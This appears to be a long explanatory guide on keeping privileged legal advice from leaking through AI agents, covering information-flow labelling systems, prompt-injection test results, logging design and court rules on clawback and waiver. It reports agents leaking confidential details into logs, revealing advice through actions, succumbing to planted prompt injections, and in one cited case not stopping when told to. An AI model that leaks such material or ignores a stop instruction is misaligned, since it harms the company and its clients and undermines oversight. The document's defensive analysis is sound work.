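Legal advice seems to be the kind of content that agents protect worst, because a lawyer's view of a claim has no fixed format for them to recognize. *AgentCIScope* (2026) tested 12 agents on work across applications such as Gmail, Slack and Google Docs, and found that they protected identifiers and passwords far better than information that was sensitive because of its context.

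Warning labels do not reliably help either. *PrivacyPeek* (2026) includes 44 cases in which the sensitive text carried a banner such as "CONFIDENTIAL" and an explicit prohibition. Only three of ten agents leaked less in those cases than in the rest. The marked cases may have been harder in other ways, so this does not show that banners increase leaks. Still, a legal department should not rely on the words "privileged and confidential" at the top of an email to prevent them.

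### How information-flow tracking works

The alternative is to follow where text came from, whatever it looks like. Security researchers have studied this approach, called information-flow control, since the 1970s. Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, applied it to language-model agents at Microsoft in a system named FIDES. For legal advice, the approach has four steps:

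1. The software attaches a label to every source before the agent reads it. The label can be the set of people who may read the document. For an email, that is the sender and the recipients.
2. Whatever the model writes gets the strictest label that follows from its inputs. If the text draws on several documents, only people who may read all of them may read it.
3. Before each outgoing action, ordinary code compares the label with the recipients. If any recipient may not read the text, the code stops the action.
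4. A named lawyer can lift the label for a particular text.

Let R(x) be the set of people who may read document x. If the text y draws on documents x₁ to xₙ, then R(y) = R(x₁) ∩ … ∩ R(xₙ), the people who may read all of those documents. The agent may send y to a group T only if everyone in T belongs to R(y) (T ⊆ R(y)). For example, suppose counsel, the manager and the planner may read one email, and the manager, the planner and an accountant may read another. Only the manager and the planner may read a text based on both.

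The inputs include everything in the context window, because nobody can reliably say which passages shaped a given sentence. The privilege label doesn't depend on the model's judgment, so rewording the legal advice cannot remove it.

A label that lists who may read a document can be applied even to privileged documents that the screen missed, because the software can take the list from the email's address lines or the folder's permissions. Counsel's memo on supplier X is in a folder that the whole purchasing department can open, so the agent could still summarize it for anyone there. But it could not email the summary to the supplier, who is not on the list.

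Only a lawyer acting with the company's authority should be able to lift a label, and the release should be narrow. *Agent libOS* (2026) describes a release that works once, for one destination and for exactly the content the person approved. If the agent rewords the text afterwards, it has to ask for approval again.

The lawyer also needs to see what she is releasing. *Agenra* (2026), which describes a language for such rules, lets a company require a review after an agent reads a document and before it sends anything. But it warns that a review does not prove the reviewer saw every input, and that changing a label does not remove the secret from the text. If the software asks the lawyer to approve twenty messages a day, she may soon approve them without reading them.

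### One email, from advice to slide

Suppose counsel emails the purchasing manager and her planner that the claim against supplier X is weak and that the company should settle for about $400,000. The table shows how the advice moves through the manager's agent. Counsel and everyone in the purchasing department may read the project files. An outside logistics consultant may also read the delivery schedule.

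| Step | What the agent draws on | Who may read the result | What the check does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Project summary | Counsel's email, project files, delivery schedule | Counsel, manager, planner | Lets the manager see it, but stops the agent from posting it in the department's channel |
| Saved memory | The summary | Counsel, manager, planner | Allows it, because only the manager's sessions can open the note |
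| Slide, three weeks later | The note and the delivery schedule | Counsel, manager, planner | Lets the agent save the slide in the manager's own folder |
| Email to the consultant | The slide | Counsel, manager, planner | Stops the email, because the consultant may not read the slide |

By the last step, the advice has become a line such as "Dispute with X: expect to close at about $400,000". Neither the manager nor the consultant would recognize that as legal advice. Without the check, the company would probably have lost attorney-client privilege over it, as Bitdeer did, but not work-product protection.

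The simplest remedy is for the agent to discard the slide and make a new one from the delivery schedule alone. The consultant may read the schedule, so the email goes out. If the manager insists on the old slide, counsel can delete the line about the settlement and release the rest.

This protection works only if the agent's memory keeps the label. According to *MemLineage* (2026), FIDES erases its labels at the end of each run. A note saved on Monday would then have no label three weeks later, and the agent would send the slide. *MemLineage* avoids this by attaching the label to the memory entry.

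The check also covers only the agent's actions. The manager can still copy the summary into an email by hand, and FIDES assumes that showing an answer to the user is harmless. A company can reduce this risk by listing the permitted readers above the answer, or by saving the summary with a sensitivity label that encrypts it, so that outsiders can't open the file even if she attaches it to an email.

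### What the tests of these systems found

Most tests of information-flow tracking concern prompt injection, so the same systems also label whether a text comes from a trusted source and stop untrusted text from triggering actions such as payments. Costa and colleagues tested FIDES with OpenAI's GPT-4o on AgentDojo, a set of 97 simulated tasks with planted attacks. The attacks succeeded 152 times against an ordinary agent without checks, and none succeeded when the checks were on.

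The checks also stopped a lot of legitimate work. The table shows the share of tasks that agents completed when nobody attacked them.

| Type of task | Ordinary agent, no checks | Ordinary agent with checks | FIDES with checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office work | 75% | 37% | 59% |
| Travel booking | 70% | 73% | 41% |
| Banking | 99% | 38% | 53% |
| Slack messages | 93% | 20% | 48% |

FIDES usually beats the ordinary agent with checks because it can handle text without reading it. When a tool returns restricted text, the software stores it and gives the model only a name for it, such as "body of email 1". The model can ask the software to forward that item to the planner. The restricted text never enters the model's context, so the rest of the session stays unrestricted. Better models use this method well, and with o1, an OpenAI reasoning model, FIDES completed 68% of the travel tasks.

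In *SPA*, Girrens and Wang (2026) describe a system in which the model writes a complete plan before it sees any document. Software checks the whole plan and then carries it out. Results stay in storage with their labels, and a later session sees only a short description of each. The model writes that description before it opens anything, so the description cannot contain counsel's figure. CaMeL, an earlier system they describe, also separates planning from reading. It records where each piece of data came from and who may receive it, but its protection depends on someone writing a correct rule for every tool.

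In tests with a small OpenAI model, SPA's label checks cut the share of tasks completed from 53% to 29%. When each task ran over several requests, the share fell from 62.5% to 35.3%. The checks added little protection because planning in advance had already reduced the share of attacks that succeeded to 0.4%, and the labels stopped the remaining four attacks.

Nobody seems to have measured how useful an agent remains when it tracks only legal advice, and these losses do not predict it. Most of SPA's rejections came from its rules about untrusted text, and the FIDES tests hid text from the model only when it was untrusted, never because it was confidential. A company that wants only to keep legal advice from outsiders can leave out the rules about untrusted text, but it then needs another defense against prompt injection.

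An agent can also reveal advice through its actions. Suppose it learns that counsel recommends settling and then invites supplier X to a mediation. The invitation contains none of counsel's words, but the supplier can guess the advice. FIDES does not guarantee protection against this. In a comparison in *Ghost in the Agent* (2026), it missed 23 of the 40 cases of this kind. SPA treats any step that depends on restricted information as restricted too, so it would stop the invitation.

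### When one email locks a whole session

The main weakness of tracking is over-labeling, which researchers also call label creep. Once counsel's email is in the context window, everything the agent writes afterwards gets the email's label, even if it is unrelated. For example, if a manager asks about supplier X in the morning and her agent reads the email to answer, the agent will refuse that afternoon to send a colleague the minutes of an unrelated meeting.

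Lists of readers make this worse. If the agent reads one email between the manager and the planner and another between the manager and the accountant, only the manager appears on both lists. The agent can then no longer send anything to anyone but the manager, so it can't even write to the planner about the planner's own email. After forty emails, most sessions would be this restricted.

A company can avoid much of this with three or four broad labels, such as "public", "supplier X and staff", "staff only" and "legal". Ordinary emails between colleagues get the "staff only" label, so the agent can still write to a colleague after reading them. Legal advice that the screen missed could spread inside the company, but courts rarely take away privilege for that, and the check would still stop the advice from going outside. Orders and past correspondence with supplier X get the "supplier X and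 staff" label, so the agent can still confirm a delivery date with the supplier.

*Ghost in the Agent* introduces a competing tracker, NeuroTaint, which looks for signs that the restricted text actually influenced the output. In the paper's tests, FIDES wrongly raised an alarm in 94 of 140 harmless cases, and NeuroTaint in one. But in 14 other harmless cases, where the sources covered similar topics, NeuroTaint raised a false alarm every time and FIDES nine times. A folder about one dispute is full of documents on similar topics, so NeuroTaint may lose its advantage where a legal department most needs it.

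The way a company divides work among agents also affects how many of their steps are restricted. In *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, Gregory, Domico and colleagues (2026) simulated teams of agents without using a language model and counted the steps that ran under a restricted label. Teams that sent every message through a central coordinator did worst, because the coordinator picked up every label. In one comparison, their share of restricted steps was about 5 percentage points higher than under the best possible arrangement. Giving all the sensitive sources to one agent helped, but even the best arrangement left many steps restricted.

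The easiest remedy is to keep sessions short. In the running example, a single task had about an 8% chance of reading a privileged document. A session of ten such tasks has about a 57% chance of reading at least one, and the legal advice then stays in the context for the remaining tasks. If the agent starts a new session for each task, a privileged document affects only the task that read it. This works only if the agent doesn't automatically save notes at the end of a session, since an unlabeled note would carry the advice into the next one.

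Using a separate model to read documents can also keep the advice out of the main agent's context. In FIDES, the agent can have a second model, which has no tools, read a stored document and answer in a restricted form, such as yes or no or one item from a fixed list. The manager's agent could have that model classify an email as concerning a delivery date, an invoice or something else, and would receive only the category.

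Costa and colleagues designed these restricted answers mainly against prompt injection, since an attacker can do little with a single yes or no, but did not include them in the version they tested. Restricted answers protect secrets less well. A one-word answer to "Does counsel think the claim is weak?" is itself legal advice. Ten yes-or-no questions can distinguish 1,024 possibilities, enough to find a settlement figure below about a million dollars to the nearest thousand. The company should therefore fix the permitted questions in advance rather than let the agent make up its own.

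Finer labels are meant to reflect only the inputs that shaped an answer. *Sightline* (2026) removed half of the unnecessary labels in a test with a small open model, but it missed a real flow of information in 3.9% of the test episodes. That miss rate may be acceptable for a draft that stays inside the company, but it is too high for emails to an opponent. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) treats the right unit for labels as an open question, because a language model reads its whole context as one stream of text.

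Running the task again without the restricted document is safer, as in the slide example. If the new answer is about as good, the agent can use it, and no one has to decide whether the document influenced the first answer. This doubles the computing only for the tasks that are rerun.

When a useful message still fails the check, another model can review it before a lawyer does. *Confuse the Model, Control the Flow* (2026) describes a separate model that receives only the restricted records and the proposed message. It answers "SAFE" or "BLOCKED" without giving a reason, because a reason could reveal the secret. That answer could be enough for messages to colleagues, but counsel should still decide on messages to outsiders, since the model may miss a paraphrase.

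### Logs

The company needs logs so that it can list what an agent read and sent, whether for a court, as in *Tate*, or for its own tests. But a log that stores everything the agent handled is a large collection of privileged text, and usually more people can open it than can open the legal department's folders.

Privileged content can also end up in logs. *AgentLeak* found confidential details more often in logs than in the requests that agents sent to tools. With Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the rates were 85% for logs and 74% for tool requests. The rates were higher for logs because they included the model's reasoning, where an agent may write down counsel's figure even if it decides not to use it.

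Keeping two logs makes sense. One, an event log, records the time, the user, the number and version of each document, its label, the recipients of each message and the result of each check. It contains no text from documents or messages and no file names, since a title can reveal the advice. Security staff can read it without learning what counsel said, and it has enough detail to produce a list like the one in *Tate*.

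A content log holds the passages and the agent's reasoning and answers. The company needs it to check whether a message repeated legal advice, so it should record messages exactly as sent. Only a few named people in the legal department should be able to open it, and the software should record each time they do. Sinha and colleagues suggest logging a code computed from each step's content, so that a lawyer can trace a decision back to the exact passage and notice if anyone has altered the record.

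If lawyers sample the agent's work every month, the company can delete the content log after 90 days, which leaves time to notice and investigate a problem. The event log is much less sensitive, and a dispute about waiver may start years later, so the company should keep it at least until the matter closes. Two legal duties override any deletion schedule. Once the company expects a lawsuit, it must preserve relevant records, which may include the agent's logs. If a protective order requires the company to destroy an opponent's documents, it must also delete any passages from them in its logs. Both duties are easier to meet if each such case has its own logs.

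Many companies also send their logs to an outside monitoring service, which then holds the privileged advice too. They should send it only the event log. AI agents that read logs to diagnose faults should also get only the event log, because an agent that can open the content log can read every privileged passage that any other agent has read, including passages from matters the company had kept separate.

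## What to do after an agent has read or sent privileged material

Suppose the event log shows that the purchasing manager's agent opened counsel's memo on supplier X and put its conclusions into a summary. If only the manager has seen the summary, the company mostly needs to remove the copies of the privileged material. If she has emailed it to the supplier, the company's actions over the next few days may decide whether a court lets it keep the privilege.

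Courts already have a procedure, the clawback, that lets a privilege holder get back material disclosed by mistake and bar its use. It is based on the assumption that the recipient can find every copy, which is often possible when the material is in a folder of files but much less often when an agent has handled it.

### The rules and where each one stops

Rule 502 limits when a disclosure waives privilege. The U.S. Government Publishing Office's *Federal Rules of Evidence* (2023) contains the rule and an explanatory note by the judges' advisory committee that drafted it. Four parts of the rule matter here.

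| Part | Effect | Where it stops |
|---|---|---|
| 502(a) | A waiver extends to undisclosed documents only if it was intentional, they concern the same subject, and fairness requires considering them together | Disclosures in a federal proceeding or to a federal agency |
| 502(b) | An inadvertent disclosure waives nothing if the holder took reasonable steps to prevent it and promptly took reasonable steps to correct it | The same |
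| 502(d) | A federal judge may order that disclosures connected with the case do not waive privilege there or in any other federal or state proceeding | Disclosures connected with that case |
| 502(e) | The parties may agree on the effect of a disclosure in a federal proceeding | Binds only the parties, unless a court puts it in an order |

*Rule 26. Duty to Disclose; General Provisions Governing Discovery* sets out what a recipient must do when someone has handed over privileged information in a lawsuit (Federal Rule of Civil Procedure 26(b)(5)(B)). Once the sender notifies the recipient of its privilege claim and the basis for it, the recipient must promptly return, sequester or destroy the information "and any copies it has". The recipient must not use or disclose the information until the claim is resolved, and must take reasonable steps to retrieve anything it passed on before the notice.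 It may also give the information to the judge under seal and ask for a ruling. The sender must preserve the information until the claim is resolved.

Neither rule covers an email to a supplier in the ordinary course of business. However, the recipient's lawyer has an ethical duty even when there is no lawsuit. The American Bar Association's *Rule 4.4 Respect for Rights of Third Persons*, a model that states adapt, requires lawyers to promptly notify the sender if they receive a document about their client's matter and know, or reasonably should know, that it was sent by mistake. The New York City Bar Association (2023) explains that New York's version applies equally to business deals but requires only that notice.

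Some states require more. Arizona also requires the lawyer to preserve the status quo for a reasonable time so that the sender can act, according to *4.4:300 Receipt of Inadvertently Transmitted Documents*. California's rule, which Servias quotes in *If You Receive Information Which Could Be Opposing Parties’ Attorney-Client Communication*, requires lawyers to examine the writing no more than they need to see that it is privileged.

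### The first steps in every case

The order of these steps matters, because people tend to start by deleting things.

1. Stop the agent by taking away its credentials and tools, because an instruction to stop may not work, as in *Capconvert*. The company should also pause scheduled jobs and any process that saves notes at the end of a session, and leave the session itself intact for now.
2. Preserve the record. Someone should copy the session, the logs and the exact messages the agent sent, and note which versions of the model and the screen were running and who had permission to open the document. The copies belong in a store that only counsel can open. Any automatic deletion of the logs has to stop.
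3. List the copies. The event log shows which sessions opened the document and everything those sessions wrote, so the search can start from the document's number and follow the trail through summaries, memory notes and index entries.
4. Tell counsel without repeating the advice. An IT ticket that quotes the memo creates another copy, and another agent may read the ticket.
5. Give notice to whoever received the material. Counsel should write it, since a manager may explain too much.

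Nobody should ask the agent what it did. The question brings the privileged text into another answer, which may be false anyway.

### Your agent showed the material to the wrong colleague

Agents will often read privileged material. Even with the legal department's stores closed to agents and a screen that misses 500 documents, an agent that opens 6,000 random documents a day would open about three privileged ones. Counsel can't meet about each one and doesn't need to, because courts rarely take privilege away over internal circulation.

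Software can delete the summary from the colleague's chat history and the agent's memory once counsel has a copy. Counsel can then send the colleague a short note saying that the answer contained legal advice, that she shouldn't forward it, and that she should reply if she already has. Her reply matters most, because forwarding the answer may disclose the advice to an outsider. It also helps to find out which other documents reached her agent the same way, since a permission that exposed one memo has probably exposed others stored near it.

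An internal disclosure is more serious when the material belongs to someone else. If a law firm's agent shows one client's file to a lawyer who acts against that client, the firm will probably have to tell the client. American Inns of Court's *'Do They Know They Produced That?'* cites a separate model rule that requires lawyers to make reasonable efforts to prevent unauthorized access to client information, so the firm may also have to explain how the agent got access to the file.

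If the colleague's agent read an opponent's file covered by a protective order, the company may have breached the order, and counsel should give the opponent a full account the first time. Alan Tillman gave his account of his Codex folder in stages. Robinson reports that in October 2026 the judge barred both sides from giving an AI platform access to each other's confidential information until the court ruled.

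### Your agent sent it outside

If the summary has gone to the manager's contact at supplier X, counsel should write to the supplier the same day. The letter should identify the email by date and subject, claim attorney-client privilege and work-product protection, and give a general basis, such as "advice of in-house counsel about a dispute", without describing the advice. It should ask the supplier to stop reading, delete the email, name everyone who received it, and check whether any AI tool has read or indexed the mailbox.

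The contact has no duty under Rule 4.4(b), which binds only lawyers. If the supplier has a lawyer in the dispute, the letter should go to that lawyer, as ethics rules generally require. The company can also prepare by adding a clause to its supply contracts that requires each side to return privileged material sent by mistake, including copies in AI tools. The clause binds the supplier but not a regulator or other opponent who later argues that the company waived the privilege.

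Whether the company waived privilege depends on which law applies. When the advisory committee drafted Rule 502, it found courts divided three ways. A few required an intentional disclosure for waiver, a few treated any disclosure as waiver, and most asked whether the holder had been careless and slow to ask for the document back. Rosen and Galvan (2026) note in *The limits of inadvertent disclosure* that an inadvertent production does not by itself waive privilege under California's evidence code. A company that does business in many states can't choose where its agent will make a mistake, so it should act as though a court will examine how careful it was and how quickly it asked for the document back.

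An opponent may also argue that the disclosure was not inadvertent, because the agent composed the email and selected the recipient. The better answer is that neither the agent nor the purchasing manager had authority to waive the privilege. But the judge in *Capconvert* gave no weight to the distinction between a user's conduct and his agent's, and a company that let an agent email outsiders without review chose to run that risk. A court might well call the disclosure careless, even if it accepts that nobody intended it.

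If the material reached only the AI vendor, counsel should ask the vendor to delete it under the contract. The request should not call the vendor a third party, since an opponent would later want to prove that it is one.

### How courts judge reasonable steps

The committee left "reasonable steps" undefined. Judges may still use the older five-factor test, which considers the precautions taken, how quickly the error was corrected, the scope of discovery, the extent of the disclosure and overall fairness. They may also consider how many documents there were and how little time the party had. The holder doesn't have to search for mistakes after handing documents over, but it must follow up on "any obvious indications" of one. An alert in an agent's log could easily count as such an indication, even if nobody read it.

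*Victor Stanley v. Creative Pipe* (2008), from the federal court in Maryland, is the most useful decision for anyone who screens files for privilege. The defendants searched their files for privileged documents with about 70 keywords, then handed over 165 documents that they later said were privileged. Magistrate Judge Paul Grimm held that they had waived the privilege. They had not shown how they chose the keywords, whether the people who chose them were qualified, or whether anyone had tested the search by sampling the results. They had also dropped an earlier request for a clawback agreement. Grimm ruled a few months before Rule 502 became law, but the points he raised are still the obvious ones to check when asking whether a party took reasonable steps to prevent disclosure.

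In *Harleysville v. Holding Funeral Home* (2017), an insurer's investigator put a claims file in an online folder that anyone with the link could open without a password. The opposing lawyers received the link in response to a subpoena and downloaded the file. The magistrate judge compared the upload to leaving the file on a bench in a public square and held that the insurer had waived the privilege. She also made the opposing lawyers pay the costs of the dispute, because they had used the link without telling the insurer or asking the court. On review, the district judge held that the disclosure was inadvertent and that the privilege survived. If an agent saved a summary of privileged material to a folder with an open sharing link, the company would be in much the same position as the insurer. It might keep the privilege, but the judges' disagreement makes that uncertain.

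No court seems to have decided whether a company that relied on a language-model screen took reasonable steps. The committee's note helps the company because it says that a party using "advanced analytical software applications and linguistic tools" to screen for privilege may be found to have taken reasonable steps. The Sedona Conference, a legal research institute, also recommends search technology and technology-assisted review for this work. Careful people miss documents too. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Brief of Amici Curiae Chamber of Commerce of the United States* (2026) describes a 1970s case in which IBM had 90 days to hand over 17 million pages. IBM used hired reviewers, two rounds of lawyers and a final lawyer in the production room, but 1,138 privileged documents still got through. The Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, held that IBM had not waived the privilege.

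But the note says only that such software "may" be enough, depending on the circumstances, and IBM's were unusual because a court had set the deadline. A company can choose when to connect an agent to its mailboxes. If it never tested its screen, it would have to answer Grimm's question about sampling with a vendor's accuracy figure from another company's documents, which is weak evidence of how well the screen works on the company's own documents.

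An untested screen is therefore probably better than none, but it is a weak defense. Testing it takes relatively little work, because a lawyer can read a sample of 1,500 passed documents in about 25 hours. The company then has to act on the result. If the test showed 70% recall and the company left the agent running on live disputes, the test would become its opponent's best evidence. A judge may also ask why the agent could email an opponent at all, and even an excellent screen would not justify that access.

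### Court orders that remove the question of care

An order under Rule 502(d) can protect documents "irrespective of the care taken by the disclosing party", in the committee's words. A judge can issue one without the parties' agreement, and it binds people outside the case.

The time to ask for a non-waiver order is at the start of a lawsuit. Amendments to the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure that the U.S. Supreme Court (2025) sent to Congress took effect on December 1, 2025. The parties' discovery plan must now cover when and how they will list the documents they withhold as privileged, and the judge's scheduling order may cover it too. In *December 2025 Privilege Protection Amendments to Fed.R.Civ.P. 16 and 26*, Berman (2026) reads the changes as encouraging non-waiver orders. That is a fair reading of their likely effect, but the rules already mentioned such orders, and the new wording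 concerns the lists.

A dispute involving Uber shows that even such an order may not be enough. A federal court in California is jointly handling thousands of cases brought by passengers who say Uber drivers sexually assaulted them. The court had issued a 502(d) order, and according to LCJ, an association that backs Uber, the company handed over 1.7 million documents in reliance on it. While reviewing its privilege claims a second time, Uber withdrew some and released those documents, then asked for 42 of them back. The magistrate judge ruled that Uber had given up the right to reclaim documents it had first marked as privileged and then unmarked, and the district judge let the ruling stand.

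The Chamber of Commerce, which also backs Uber, argues that the order did not require care and that the court effectively added that requirement. It cites a March 2026 ruling from the same district, *Entrepreneur Media v. Meta*, in which a judge refused to add such a requirement to an order because doing so "largely saps the 502(d) order of any value". The text of the rule supports the Chamber. But according to Law360's *'Lessons Learned': 9th Circ. Judge Doubts Uber Clawback Bid*, an appeals judge who heard Uber's case in the fall of 2026 told its lawyer, "At a certain point, we have to say stop, put your pencils down".

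The Uber ruling suggests a distinction between a slip and a decision. If a company's screen passes a memo that nobody looked at, the company is asking the court to excuse a slip, but if a lawyer released the memo from quarantine and later regretted it, the company is closer to Uber's position. An order can deal with this by stating that withdrawing a privilege claim by mistake is not a waiver. It can also define copies to include index entries, memory notes and summaries, ban the use of clawed-back documents to train a model, and set a date by which each side's AI vendors must delete them.

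An order covers only disclosures connected with the lawsuit before the court that issues it, so it would not cover the manager's email to supplier X, sent months before anyone sued. According to the committee's note, a judge also cannot use an order to decide the effect of a separate disclosure of the same information in another proceeding. A company that uses a vendor's model to prepare its documents for a case might ask the judge to declare that this use does not waive privilege, since the use looks like a disclosure connected with the litigation. That request would be new, and it would not help with the agents in the purchasing department.

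An order also doesn't make supplier X forget the $400,000 figure. The company can keep the email out of evidence, but it can't expect the supplier to open negotiations at $200,000.

### Your agent read an opponent's privileged document

Suppose supplier X has sued a company, and the supplier's lawyers hand over 40,000 files. The company's agent indexes them overnight and writes a summary, which includes a paragraph on the opinion of the supplier's own lawyers that its contract is badly drafted. A paralegal opens the summary at nine the next morning.

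The notice duty depends on what a lawyer knows or reasonably should know. Rosen and Galvan explain that in *Rico v. Mitsubishi* (2007) the California Supreme Court applied an objective test, asking whether a reasonably competent lawyer would conclude that the material was privileged. If the agent's summary had described the file as advice from the supplier's counsel, the company's lawyers could hardly claim three weeks later that they didn't know it was privileged. Rosen and Galvan advise recipients not to let incoming documents sit unread for long, because courts consider how promptly recipients acted. If an agent reads everything in a night, courts will probably expect the recipient to act sooner.

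The company's lawyers should take these steps:

- Stop the session, and tell everyone who opened the summary to stop reading and not to discuss it.
- Have a lawyer from outside the case team look at the file just long enough to decide whether it appears privileged.
- Notify the supplier's lawyers at once, without waiting for them to notice.
- Sequester the file and everything derived from it. Destroying it at this point could leave the judge with nothing to rule on and the company unable to prove what its agent did.
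- Retrieve whatever went further, such as a copy sent to an expert witness.

If the lawyers think the claim of privilege is wrong, they can ask the judge to decide, but they can't use the document first. McGuireWoods' *Can You Use an Inadvertently Produced Privileged Document in Deposition?* describes *All About Equine v. Byrd*, an April 2026 California ruling that requires the recipient to notify the sender and then either reach an agreement or ask the court for guidance.

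The duty to return material sent by mistake has limits. In *Popa v. Simpson*, decided in California in June 2026, one side's lawyers mistakenly sent an annotated index with a Dropbox link to text messages, photographs and other evidence. The recipients agreed to destroy the index but kept the evidence. The trial judge disqualified them, and the appeals court reversed, partly because the untitled index was not obviously privileged and partly because the files behind the link were ordinary evidence. A company whose agent has read one privileged memo among 40,000 files therefore doesn't have to delete the whole collection, but it needs to delete or rewrite any summary that drew on the memo, including the paragraphs that look harmless.

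A company can avoid most of this by screening incoming documents before its agent reads them and including the opponent's lawyers among the names it screens for. Probably few companies think to do this, because the privilege belongs to someone else.

### When reading costs a lawyer the case

A court that thinks a lawyer has gained an unfair advantage from privileged material can remove the lawyer from the case. The client then has to find and pay a replacement. California has the most developed law on this, and its recent decisions depend largely on what the lawyers did after they got the documents.

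Proskauer's *Guardian Storage Centers, LLC v. Simpson* (2026) describes a case in which a former employee gave her lawyers three emails between the company's counsel and its owners and officers. The lawyers reviewed them "in depth", did not tell the company, refused to return them and planned to use them. The trial judge declined to disqualify the lawyers, but the appeals court held that this was an abuse of discretion. The California Court of Appeal's *Johnson v. Dept. of Transportation* (2025) upheld a disqualification to prevent an unfair advantage.

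In a 2017 case summarized by Justia, the law firm Gibson Dunn received a copy of a potentially privileged email, did not recognize that it might be privileged, then analyzed and used it after its owner objected. The appeals court left the firm's disqualification in place. An agent that summarizes a privileged email without flagging it could likewise cause a firm to overlook the privilege, though the firm could still stop using the email when the owner objected.

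In *URS v. Atkinson/Walsh*, an unpublished decision, the appeals court reversed a disqualification. K&L Gates' *Urs Corp. v. Atkinson/Walsh Joint Venture* (2018) attributes the reversal to the sufficient destruction of documents in a cloud repository. This is the closest precedent for an agent because the court accepted that removing files from a hosted system can repair the harm. Courts can also order the cleanup. The Daily Journal's *O.C. judge rebukes firm over privileged emails, weighs disqualification* (2025) reports that an Orange County judge said he would likely order a law firm to find and destroy privileged documents it had received from a former insider.

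None of these cases settles whether a legal team gains anything when its agent reads the opponent's memo but no person opens the agent's summary. It probably doesn't, provided that the agent did nothing further with what it read and the logs prove that no one opened the summary. The team can then drop the session and start again, which costs far less than replacing a law firm. Once a lawyer has read the summary, she is in the same position as if she had read the memo, and a new agent doesn't help. The opponent also has to believe the logs, which the company wrote. A judge who doubts them may go further than the facts strictly require, as the judge in *Sullivan* did when he suppressed harmless images too.

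### What an agent can give back

Clawback works better with agents than with people in one respect: a company can delete the session in which an agent read a privileged memo and rerun the task in a new session without it, whereas a lawyer who has read the memo can promise not to use it but can't forget it. If the company keeps both sets of results under seal, it can also show a judge how much difference the memo made.

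Saved memory is nearly as easy to clean up if each note lists the numbers of the documents it came from. But some agents periodically merge old notes into shorter ones, and a merged note may no longer list its sources. The safe remedy then is to restore the memory to its state before the incident, which also erases anything the agent has learned since.

Deleting a privileged file does not always delete its passages from a search index, and deleting the passages is not enough if their embeddings remain. *Text Embeddings Reveal (Almost) As Much As Text* (Morris et al., 2023) showed that 92% of 32-token passages, each roughly two dozen words, could be recovered exactly from their embeddings with access to the model that had produced them. The company should therefore treat embeddings of counsel's memo as copies of it. Many databases that store embeddings first mark an entry as deleted and physically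 remove it only later, so the company should force that cleanup and clear any cached results. It should then check the deletion by searching for distinctive sentences from the memo and its summaries, using an account that used to find them.

Companies seldom edit backups, and many can't remove a single document from them. A company can realistically promise to let the backups expire on a stated date, keep agents away from them, and keep a list of deletions to repeat if anyone restores a backup. A judge may well accept this, since Rule 26(b)(5)(B) allows a party to sequester material instead of destroying it, and a locked backup is arguably sequestered.

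The company can't control the vendor's copies, as Tillman found when he could not certify deletion. Short retention helps more than a deletion request, because a vendor that keeps data for seven days will usually have deleted it before the company's lawyers can ask for deletion. A lawsuit against the vendor can still prevent deletion. In 2025 a federal court in New York hearing the *New York Times*'s copyright case ordered OpenAI to keep chat logs that it would otherwise have deleted. OpenAI said the order did not affect its enterprise customers, but a later order might not make the same exception.

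Privileged material is hardest to remove once a model has been trained on it. Most vendors promise business customers not to train on their data, so this is more likely to happen when a company trains a model on its own emails to teach it the house style. The privileged text then affects the model's parameters, the millions or billions of numbers that determine its output, and no one can tell which changes came from counsel's memo. Researchers have developed "unlearning" methods that adjust a trained model until it no longer reproduces chosen material. *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization* (Zhang et al., 2024) reports that models treated with methods meant to preserve their other abilities still retained an average of 21% of the knowledge they were supposed to have lost. Rounding the models' parameters to four bits, a routine way to make models cheaper to run, raised the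 figure to 83%. Newer methods may do better, but a lawyer should not certify to a court that an unlearned model retains none of the privileged material.

The dependable remedy for a model trained on a privileged document is to delete the model and train another without the document. In 2021 the U.S. Federal Trade Commission required Everalbum, the maker of a photo app, to delete the face-recognition models it had built with users' photos. *Machine Unlearning* (Bourtoule et al., 2021) proposes training separate models on separate slices of the data, so that removing a document means retraining only one of them. For a small in-house model, it is simpler to keep a list of the documents used to train each version and to train only on documents that have passed the privilege screen.

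Deleting the material does not reverse decisions already made. If the agent read the supplier's memo on Monday and the company raised its settlement demand on Wednesday, the supplier will say the memo was the reason. The company's best reply is a record showing that the person who set the figure had not seen the agent's work, or had written the figure down before Monday. Without such a record, she could withdraw the demand and hand the decision to a colleague who has read neither the memo nor the agent's summary, but the supplier would still have reason to suspect any new figure close to the old one.
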